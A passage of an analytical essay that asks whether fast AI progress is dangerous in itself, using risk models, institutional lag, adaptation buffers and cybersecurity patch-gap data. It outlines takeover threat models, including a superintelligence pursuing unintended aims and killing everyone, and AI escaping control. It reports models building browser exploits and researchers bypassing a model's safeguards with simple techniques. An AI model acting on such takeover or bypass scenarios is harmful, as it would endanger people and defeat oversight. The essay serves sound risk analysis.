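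Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem to be right that organisations change slowly, but their argument is much weaker for tools that individuals can adopt on their own. An institution can face both speeds at once. Almost all British undergraduates used AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release, while their universities were still deciding how to respond. A hospital regulator may have more time, because hospitals have to test and approve a system before doctors rely on it.

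### Uses that do not need wide adoption

Slow adoption of AI by most organisations offers little protection if a few users can affect everyone else. Cyberattacks are the clearest case. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each by studying developers' fixes that had not yet reached users. An attacker could target Firefox's more than 200 million users even if no ordinary company had adopted AI.

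For developers, the critical delay is the time between writing a fix and getting it onto people's computers. A delay of a few weeks may have been safe when an expert needed that long to turn the fix into an attack. It is no longer safe if a model can do the same work sooner and for $1,000, no matter how slowly banks and hospitals are adopting AI.

The ability to carry out cyberattacks with AI does not automatically lead to more harm. The number of cyber incidents has stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5, according to data Epoch AI highlighted in October 2026. Defenders can use AI too, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that tools for finding software flaws tend to help defenders more than attackers. But defenders benefit only once they install the fixes, so they depend on a kind of adoption that attackers don't need.

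AI can speed up AI research with even fewer users. If it makes a few thousand people at one company much more productive, the most advanced models can improve faster while the rest of the economy works as before. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits would still delay hospitals and factories in using the resulting systems, but would not delay the laboratory in using them to build the next ones. A regulator overseeing the laboratory's safety has to keep up with models the public has never used, and may have no reliable figures on how quickly they are improving.

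## Is fast AI progress a risk apart from the level it reaches?

Imagine that AI will one day do any job that a person can do at a computer. Society could reach that point after forty years or after four. Speed is a risk in its own right if the four-year version is more dangerous, even though AI can do exactly the same things at the end of both. People who believe this usually argue along these lines:

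1. Each advance in AI creates problems that need a response.
2. Responses take time, which does not shrink in proportion when AI advances faster.
3. Problems do lasting harm until someone responds.
4. Therefore, the same advance is more dangerous when it happens in fewer years.

The three premises are all at least partly true, but they don't quite add up to the conclusion.

### Do the premises hold?

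Because of AI, teachers can no longer judge what pupils can do from essays written at home, and cheap AI-built attacks have made slow software updates dangerous. But faster progress can also reduce the number of problems AI creates, because some exist only at an intermediate stage. A school might spend two years writing rules for chatbots that can draft single paragraphs, then discard them when chatbots can write whole essays. If AI passes through that stage in a month, the school avoids that work. Faster progress also brings remedies sooner, such as AI that finds software flaws before attackers do.

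AI can also help institutions respond faster. Suppose a regulator needs three years to research and draft a rule, and one more for a public consultation that the law requires. If AI makes the research and drafting ten times as fast, the total falls from four years to 1.3. But if AI itself is advancing ten times as fast, the regulator ends up about three times as far behind as before. To keep up, it would have to speed up nearly every step, including waiting for people to read, argue and vote.

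MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the most extreme form of this mismatch. They expect that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that each year human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent, while the amount of research AI could do grows about 25-fold. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total would grow far faster than it does now.

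To show how disruptive that might be, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

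Fast AI progress is dangerous because it would speed up some things more than others. If everything in history had happened ten times as fast, including people's thoughts, the same events would simply have come sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help people decide faster, but elections, meetings and human brains would still limit how fast they could go. Research that needs only a computer would also speed up more than research that needs slow experiments, such as drug development, so threats that someone can design on a computer might arrive well before the medicines to counter them.

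The missile crisis is good evidence that leaders need time to make a dangerous decision well, but weaker evidence about technological progress, because faster research doesn't by itself shorten a confrontation between two governments. Faster progress would mainly bring confrontations closer together and leave less time to learn from each. After the real crisis, the Americans and Soviets took most of a year to set up a direct communications link. In the compressed decade, ten times as much would have happened in that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that the faster century would pose problems of its own, not that it would be worse overall.

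Whether a delayed response does lasting harm depends on the problem. Residents of the American boomtowns largely recovered once growth slowed, but many factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports never regained their earnings. A leaked design for a biological weapon, or a government that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove, could do damage that no later response would undo.

Even lasting harm doesn't make speed a separate danger, because faster change brings the harm closer together without adding to it. Suppose ten problems arise, and each does a steady amount of harm for three years until an institution responds. Together they cause thirty problem-years of harm, whether they arise one at a time over three decades or all on the same day.

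The argument therefore needs another premise, that problems do more harm together than apart. This could happen because institutions have limited capacity. Suppose one agency handles all ten problems, one at a time, and spends three years on each. If a new problem arises every three years, the total is still thirty problem-years. If all ten arise at once, the last is not solved for thirty years, and the total rises to 165.

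Simultaneous problems may also make each other worse. A surge in AI-assisted fraud does more damage if the police are already struggling with cyberattacks and the courts with large numbers of automated lawsuits. Some of the best evidence for this kind of interaction is that workers who lose their jobs in a recession suffer especially large long-term losses.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that a faster transition does more harm, and cite the loss of jobs to Chinese imports as a possible example. They also describe how a sudden rise in AI capability might do harm that a gradual one would not. Political leaders could use a temporary surge in power to take over institutions before anyone could stop them. A company with a small technical lead could gain a very large advantage over its rivals. Developers would have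 less time to add safeguards between generations of AI. These concerns are reasonable, but the paper does not estimate the size of any of these effects.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI is close to speeding up its own development without any growth in staff or computing power. In their model, this requires each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That works out at about 9 per cent a point, and the engineers probably overestimated the effect. By this measure, a century of progress in a decade is not yet under way, although Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising.

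### State risk and transition risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks, from *Superintelligence* (2014), makes the missing premise more precise. A state risk grows the longer people remain in a certain condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid impact, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because the Earth is exposed for another year. The danger of nuclear war between countries that already have the weapons is similar. The faster people leave such a condition for a safer one, the lower the total risk.

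A transition risk, which Bostrom called a step risk, comes from passing from one condition to another, such as by switching on the first AI system able to overpower its developers. Neither hurrying nor going slowly automatically reduces this risk. Bostrom remarked that running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Someone who crosses carefully can also step on a mine. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online discussion of the book, Bostrom thought the state risks of waiting for advanced AI were low compared with the transition risk of creating it.

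A simple model can combine the two. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers in it. Suppose society completes a fraction *v* of the transition to advanced AI each year, so that the whole transition takes 1/*v* years. Each of those years carries a state risk *s*, from dangers that the transition will end, and a transition risk *k*·*v*ⁿ, which rises with speed. As long as the risks are small, the total is approximately

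total risk = *s*/*v* + *k*·*v*ⁿ⁻¹

The exponent *n* measures how steeply the yearly transition risk rises with speed. If *n* = 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total transition risk is always *k*. Going faster then reduces the state risk without adding transition risk. If *n* = 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk and doubles the total transition risk. The sum of the state and transition risks is then lowest at a speed of √(*s*/*k*).

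The table uses a state risk of *s* = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent a year. With *k* = 0.01 for *n* = 1 and *k* = 0.1 for *n* = 2, both versions give the same total risk for a ten-year transition.

| Length of transition | State risk | Transition risk if *n* = 1 | Total if *n* = 1 | Transition risk if *n* = 2 | Total if *n* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.2% | 1% | 1.2% | 5% | 5.2% |
| 10 years | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
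| 50 years | 5% | 1% | 6% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

Two people could thus agree that a ten-year transition carries a 2 per cent risk and still disagree about whether to go faster. Someone who believes that *n* = 1 would want to finish in two years, while someone who believes that *n* = 2 would consider a two-year or a fifty-year transition more than twice as dangerous as a ten-year one. Knowing the risk at the present pace would not settle their disagreement, which is about whether risk rises more than in proportion to speed.

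Even if *n* = 2, the best speed depends on figures that nobody knows. The best transition would last about three years if the state risk were ten times as high, and about 32 years if *k* were ten times as high. The model also leaves out dangers that continue after the transition. If advanced AI brought a permanent yearly risk of its own, a faster transition would mean facing that risk sooner.

Institutional lag is one reason to expect *n* to be above 1. If institutions respond after a fixed delay *τ*, their lag is *vτ*. If the yearly harm is proportional to the lag, then *n* = 1, and compressing the change does not add to the total harm, as with the ten problems above. If the yearly harm grows with the square of the lag, as it does for the great tits, then *n* = 2 and *k* is proportional to *τ*², so halving the delay would double the best speed.

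This reasoning fails when the transition is shorter than the delay, because institutions then miss nearly all of it at any speed. Suppose institutions take five years to respond, and harm grows with the square of the lag. Cutting a transition from twenty years to ten increases the total harm by about 80 per cent, but cutting it from four years to two adds less than 20 per cent. If AI is already moving much faster than institutions can respond, a modest slowdown would reduce the harm only slightly.

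### When faster progress lowers the risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the most developed case that faster technological progress usually makes civilisation safer. The paper covers only catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently destroy its welfare, so its results do not apply to lesser harms such as lost jobs.

They begin with pure state risk. Each level of technology *A* carries a yearly risk *δ*(*A*), and the total is the sum, over all levels, of the yearly risk multiplied by the time spent there:

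total risk = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / (speed at level *A*) d*A*

If one level of AI carries a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, passing through it in five years instead of ten lowers the total risk from that level from 2 per cent to 1. This is true even if the next level is more dangerous, because civilisation will have to pass through that one anyway. People living through the acceleration might well think it a mistake, since the yearly risk would rise sooner, but the total risk would fall. Stopping forever would be worst of all, because a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year gives an even chance of catastrophe within about 700 years and makes it practically certain eventually.

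Acceleration helps in this model only if the yearly risk eventually falls close enough to zero. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and acceleration may only make it happen sooner. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines a similar case, in which advanced AI does not reduce the risk of extinction and faster growth raises the yearly risk. If the benefits of extra consumption shrink quickly enough as people grow richer, the best policy allows very little of this risk, no matter how much AI speeds up the economy.

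Acceleration can also lengthen a dangerous period if it brings forward the start but not the end. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts an extra year of danger as a harm of speeding up science by a year. In that case, faster science reduces the overall risk of extinction only if it also lowers the yearly risk by about 2 per cent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that growing wealth gives civilisation a reason to become safer. When people are poor, they value extra consumption highly and accept dangerous technologies to get it. As they become richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk first rises and then falls. In their model, long-term survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls by more than half each time consumption doubles.

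The philosopher David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of this argument. *Summary*, a short account of his objection, explains that this version treated consumption as the cause of the danger, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. If so, consuming less would not make people much safer. The 2024 model lets risk rise with technology but still assumes that people can buy enough safety by giving up consumption. That assumption seems more plausible for disease surveillance than for an AI system that nobody knows how to control.

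In one simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's risk to civilisation at 0.1 per cent a year and let it rise for about another 25 years before it declines. Under these assumptions, civilisation has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead by ten years' worth of progress raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, so even a modest risk from the jump itself could cancel out the gain.

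The result also assumes that safety measures keep up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a case in which they don't. Suppose the yearly risk is

*δ* = 0.01 × *A* / (1 + *t*)²

where *t* is time in years. (The factor of 0.01 is an addition here that makes the numbers easier to read.) Technology makes the world more dangerous, while safety measures improve on a timetable that faster technology does nothing to change. If technology grows with the square root of 1 + *t*, the total risk is about 2 per cent, even over an unlimited future. If it grows with the power 1.5 instead, the risk reaches about 17 per cent in the first century and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Here acceleration turns a civilisation that would probably have survived into one that cannot.

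Real institutions seem to fall between these extremes. The EU added rules for general-purpose AI to its AI Act because of ChatGPT, so its timetable was not completely fixed. But the EU needed more than four years to produce the Act, while the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model adjusts policy immediately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that policy failure can reverse their result, though they think the failure would have to be severe and long-lasting.

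They also consider transition risk. Without a policy response, they find the same dividing line as in the illustrative model. Acceleration lowers the total risk if *n* is below 1, makes no difference if *n* is 1, and raises it if *n* is above 1. The case where *n* is 1 matches the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, in which each technological step is equally dangerous no matter when people take it.

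Good policy can make faster progress safer even when *n* is above 1. As yearly risk rises, the planner spends more on safety, and one measure may protect against several dangers at once. For a brief acceleration that begins when such spending is already under way, the dividing line moves up from 1 to

1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1)

where *β* measures how strongly sacrifices reduce risk and *γ* how quickly extra consumption loses value. With the figures from their simulation, *β* = 2 and *γ* = 1.5, the dividing line would be 5. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their equation exaggerates how cheaply people can guard against simultaneous dangers. Monitoring sewage for new diseases covers many risky experiments at once, while each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Evaluating AI systems may be more like equipping laboratories, since a regulator often has to test each model separately.

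Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude, in the December 2025 version of their paper, that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, presents the paper as evidence against slowing down. But a passage it quotes from the paper supports a more limited conclusion. If risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth raises transition risk, and the safest rate may be finite, though it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. This is an argument against stopping technological progress forever, but it doesn't show that the present rate of AI progress is below the safest one.

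Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models concern technology as a whole, whereas the dispute here is about AI. They note that speeding up vaccines while holding back tools for engineering pathogens might reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything. Someone could therefore accept their main result and still want AI capabilities to grow more slowly, if research on controlling AI continued at full speed.

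### If the level decides the outcome

Another view is that AI becomes dangerous at a certain level of capability, however gradually it gets there. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the level that worries him "powerful AI". Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could work alone for weeks, and could run as millions of copies. He doubts that social and political systems are mature enough for it. But institutions can mature if they have time, so speed matters even if the danger begins at a certain level.

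Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a much stronger view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train AI systems rather than design them line by line, and therefore cannot choose exactly what the systems will pursue. Evolution, in their analogy, favoured people who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. They conclude that an AI far more capable than people would also pursue aims that nobody intended, and would kill everyone while using the world's resources to achieve those aims.

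Yudkowsky and Soares do not think companies could prevent this by advancing at an ordinary careful pace. They argue that engineers usually learn from failures, but that humanity would not survive its first failure with a superintelligent AI. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but those systems cannot overpower humanity, so success with them doesn't prove that a method will work on one that can. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can no longer reach if something breaks.

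In the illustrative model, such a danger would add a large risk that doesn't depend on *v*. Suppose that reaching superintelligence with present methods has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, whatever the speed. If *n* = 2, making the transition in ten years instead of two would raise the chance of survival only from about 9.5 to 9.8 per cent. Avoiding that level, or finding a better method before reaching it, would matter far more than the pace.

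This resembles a hard limit in biology, which a population cannot pass however much time it has. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They want a worldwide halt, and suggest that people with enhanced intelligence might eventually solve the problem. They think extra time would help if people used it to develop a new approach, but would be nearly useless if companies just built the same systems more slowly.

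Yudkowsky has also given a reason to think that speed matters before AI reaches a dangerous level. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, recalled Yudkowsky's argument that the work of building an unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than the work of building a safe one. If so, extra money and researchers would speed up unsafe AI more than safe AI, and slower economic growth would give safety researchers a better chance.

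Those who think pace matters disagree with those who don't largely about how much developers can learn from weaker systems. If methods for controlling today's AI are steps towards stronger methods, like the early mutations in the *E. coli* experiment, more time with each generation of models would help. If they lead away from the methods needed later, like the worms' early adaptations to mild salt, developers could gain years of experience and still be unprepared. The evidence so far comes only from systems that cannot overpower humanity, so it cannot settle the question.

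MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if developers can control AI, governments would still have to deal with new weapons and attempts to seize power, and decide what rights digital minds should have. AI could help with some of these problems, but others would arrive before it was capable enough. Some solutions would also have to come early, such as agreements to share power made before anyone knows who will hold it. Speed therefore still matters on this view, because people may make permanent decisions before they have had time to think them through.

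### When slow change also ends badly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a danger that doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capability. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to give people what they want.

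Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that gets its money from oil depends less on taxing its citizens, and may pay less attention to them. A government that got most of its money from AI companies, and used AI to run its offices and police, might depend on its citizens even less. Each step toward relying on AI could seem sensible, because a company or country that refused to use it would fall behind. The effects could also reinforce one another, for instance if companies that no longer needed workers used their profits to influence the government.

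In this scenario, institutions adapt to AI successfully, but they adapt to a world in which people matter less. Lag is therefore not the main problem, and helping institutions adapt faster could make the outcome worse. A slower pace would give citizens more time to notice and object, but it could also make each loss of influence too small to provoke a response. Disasters have sometimes pushed legislatures to pass long-delayed laws, as deaths from a poisonous medicine did in the United States in 1938, but a gradual decline might never produce such a disaster.

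The outcome isn't inevitable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that handing tasks to AI is not the same as permanently losing control. People may keep the right to make important decisions, the means to replace the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The oil comparison is also imperfect, because Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil and remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government has another source of money.

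If people have influence only because others need their work, they would lose that influence once AI could do all of the work more cheaply, even if progress were slow. They might avoid this by securing power that doesn't depend on their usefulness, such as enforceable rights or part ownership of AI. But they would probably have to do so while companies and governments still needed them, and faster progress would leave them less time to bargain.

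## Can adaptation be made faster?

In the simple formula for lag, *L* = *vτ*, halving an institution's delay reduces the lag as much as halving the speed of AI progress. Software security is a good test of whether people can shorten the delay, because researchers count the flaws, the fixes and the attacks. Fixing software also rarely requires a new law, so defenders usually avoid one of the slowest parts of many institutional responses.

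### Where to interrupt a harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that already exists and is spreading. The paper compares adaptation to climate policy, where governments try to limit warming but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

They trace each harm through five steps: a company develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use succeeds, and wider damage follows. Limits on AI itself act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three through avoidance, defence and remedy. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to sensitive files. The last column of the table applies the same idea to the school that has students write essays at home.

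| Kind of adaptation | What it reduces | Fraudulent emails | Home-written essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Number of harmful uses | Make staff contact details harder to find | Penalise pupils who hand in AI essays |
| Defence | Chance that a harmful use succeeds | Train staff to recognise the emails | Question pupils about their essays in person |
| Remedy | Damage after it succeeds | Keep false documents among the real ones | Let universities retest new students |

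The expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. Halving all three would cut the harm to an eighth, so modest improvements at several steps can prevent as much harm as blocking seven in eight attempts.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation becomes more important as AI gets cheaper. A government can supervise a few large developers, but it would struggle to supervise everyone who can afford to train a capable model.

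Adaptation can be very slow even when everyone knows what to do. Society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers. The framework is useful for listing possible responses, but it doesn't estimate how long any would take.

### How long is the adaptation buffer?

An adaptation buffer is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that governments should use this time to prepare, because they already know what criminals will soon be able to do. Defenders can use the best AI systems themselves. They can also take measures that need no AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic or teaching power grid operators about new kinds of attack.

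Toner thinks that trying to permanently stop a dangerous capability from spreading would fail. The most advanced system at any moment is expensive to build, so governments can find out who is building one. But any given capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper to achieve every year. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer within a couple of years. Governments would have to monitor a growing number of people and would become less effective at it.

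Governments and companies can still lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of downloadable models, or by forecasting a capability earlier and starting to prepare sooner. Toner concedes that this might not be enough if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive within a few years. She is also less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with that kind of problem.

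The buffer naturally ends when a capable open-weight model is released, since the developer cannot take the model back. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long such models take to match the best closed ones. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it became available for anyone to download on 4 November 2026, so the buffer was about two months. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release, but that gives defenders no extra time when attackers can use Kimi.

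In cybersecurity, the buffer seems to be longer. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

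AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the buffer in cybersecurity may be shrinking. The overall gap shows no such trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones, possibly because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen.

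On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* as the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

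Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities, on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The buffer therefore lasted about 143 days, or nearly five months, and Z.ai's delay accounted for about a tenth of it. This is probably consistent with Lee and Barry's estimate, because they published it in mid-October, just over six months after the Mythos announcement.

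Z.ai's safeguards did little to extend the buffer after that. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques.

### Flaws, fixes and attacks

Defenders used the five months to find flaws quickly, and participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 in critical software. Attackers can now search for flaws cheaply too. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai's model found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old.

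Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of the flaws, the same share as before. Because the total grew, that share implies about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. More exploited flaws need not mean more damage, and the number of cyber incidents had stayed flat as of October.

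Large companies can fix security flaws much faster than they used to. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft credits language models for the volume.

The people who maintain free, open-source software often have far fewer resources, and many are volunteers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The list recorded fixes for 217 flaws, about 4 per cent of the total, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. Even if maintainers had made all 217 fixes in one month, they would need about 22 more months to clear the rest at that rate. The true position may be better, since the list may omit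 some fixes and many flaws may be minor.

A patch protects users only after they install it. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* studied flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of them after a patch became available, and about 8 per cent were still unpatched after a year. Mass attacks began after a median of five days. These figures predate the AI models of 2026, which probably make attackers faster.

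Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows on 14 March 2017. The WannaCry attack used that flaw 59 days later and disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, because many computers still lacked the fix. Hospitals have reason to delay updates, since they must check that an update won't interfere with medical equipment.

Publishing a fix can even help attackers. Ament, Edelman and colleagues showed this in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), the study in which GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the model built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. It failed against Google's Chrome, though better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

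If nobody else knows about a flaw, defenders therefore have about five months before attackers can download a model that is good at finding it. That should be enough time to find the flaw, write a fix and get most users to install it, provided that someone starts work on the fix promptly. Once developers publish the fix, however, users may have only days to install it, which is far too little time for organisations that take 55 days to install half of their most urgent fixes.

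For volunteer maintainers, the main bottleneck has thus shifted from finding flaws to checking reports and writing fixes. For hospitals and many companies, it is now installing those fixes. If developers publish fixes faster but users install them no faster, users could be in more danger before installing them.

However, more flaws do not have to mean more work for users. One Windows update can contain hundreds of fixes, and a browser can install its updates automatically. Organisations can also fix the most dangerous flaws first. If they could predict which 1.4 per cent of flaws attackers would use, they could leave the rest for later. That prediction may become harder as AI makes attacks easier to build.

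Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reports that emergency security teams were under strain after a wave of serious flaws that some called "Black October". He considers the strain a sign that the system is working, with more people trying to repair the internet. That may be right, but teams would also be under strain if they were falling further behind. Researchers could tell the two apart by tracking how many flaws remain unfixed and for how long.

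### Can AI speed up the slow steps?

AI can already write fixes for some software flaws. The American defence research agency DARPA held a competition in which AI systems looked for flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In the August 2025 final, they found 54 of the 70 flaws and fixed 43. But maintainers still have to decide whether they trust a fix before they release it to millions of people.

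AI shortens only part of the delay, as with the regulator that still has to hold a public consultation. If maintainers need six days instead of 60 to check a report and write a fix, but it still takes another 55 days for half of users to install it, the total falls only from 115 days to 61.

A more ambitious approach is to prove that a program lacks certain flaws. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program behaves as required. This covers every case the proof describes, while ordinary tests try only some of them. Writing such proofs used to take experts years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found.

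Such a proof stays valid when attackers get better AI, so it resembles the tortoise's shell in Ashby's comparison, but it covers only the properties someone chose to prove. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain simple test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake, and users still have to install the improved library.

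Evidence from governments is more mixed. In a trial in late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant for three months and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial of the assistant and found no firm evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. Both trials used AI much weaker than the systems available in 2026, so the results may be better evidence of how offices work than of what AI can do.

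AI has been more clearly useful for sorting responses to public consultations, a task that often delays new rules. In 2025, the Scottish Government tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool sorted them into nearly the same themes as officials did. This could save officials weeks of reading, but it can't shorten the consultation itself or settle the disagreements in the responses.

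So far, AI has sped up searching, drafting and sorting more than making decisions and installing updates. Governments can speed up those slower steps without better AI, for instance by paying software maintainers or replacing hospital computers that can't be updated quickly. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for less time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

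### Can reliance on AI make people worse at adapting?

People who let AI solve their problems may lose the ability to solve new ones. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects evidence that this happens to some skills. Students who had unrestricted use of GPT-4 while practising scored 17 per cent lower in a later exam without it than students who had never used it. In another study, 19 experienced doctors used AI for 12 weeks to help find growths in the bowel. When they then worked without it, they found growths in about a fifth fewer patients than before the 12 weeks. The second study was not a controlled experiment, so other changes may have contributed.

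These studies show a decline in particular skills, which is less serious than losing the ability to adapt. Two mathematical models from 2026 suggest that the decline could turn into a sudden collapse.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability of workers or organisations to deal with unfamiliar problems. They maintain this ability by exploring, which means diagnosing problems, testing alternatives and correcting their own mistakes. If AI does these things for them, they explore less. Let *z* be their adaptive capacity, from 0 to 1, and *s* the amount of exploration. With the values in Battu's main example, capacity changes at the rate

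d*z*/d*t* = 4*s* *z*^*γ* (1 − *z*) − (1 − *s*)*z*

The first part is what people gain from exploring, and the second is what they lose through lack of practice. The exponent *γ* measures how much existing ability helps people build more. Battu assumes *γ* is greater than 1, reasoning that people with little ability also lack the mentors and basic knowledge they need to learn. In the example, *γ* is 2. Exploration falls from 0.85 without AI to 0.25 with maximum AI assistance.

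The table shows where capacity settles if it starts high. The last column repeats the calculation with *γ* = 1, which removes the extra help from existing ability.

| AI assistance | Exploration | Capacity if *γ* = 2 | Capacity if *γ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

With *γ* = 2, capacity falls gradually as AI assistance rises to about 0.58, and above that level it eventually collapses to zero. With *γ* = 1, capacity declines steadily over the same increase in AI use but doesn't collapse. The threshold therefore depends on an assumption about how people learn. Battu presents the figures as illustrations, not estimates from data.

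The collapse can also be permanent. In this example, once capacity drops below about 0.05, withdrawing the AI doesn't restore it, because people no longer have enough ability to learn from practice. An organisation that notices the problem earlier can still recover by using less AI.

Park and colleagues model how people's ability changes as they hand more tasks to AI. People hand over more when AI is better than they are, then get less practice and fall further behind. In their simulations, average human ability stays above 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 as long as AI capability is below 0.80. It falls to 0.59 when AI capability is 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. The steepest fall is near 0.85, though that point moves between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they change the model's other values.

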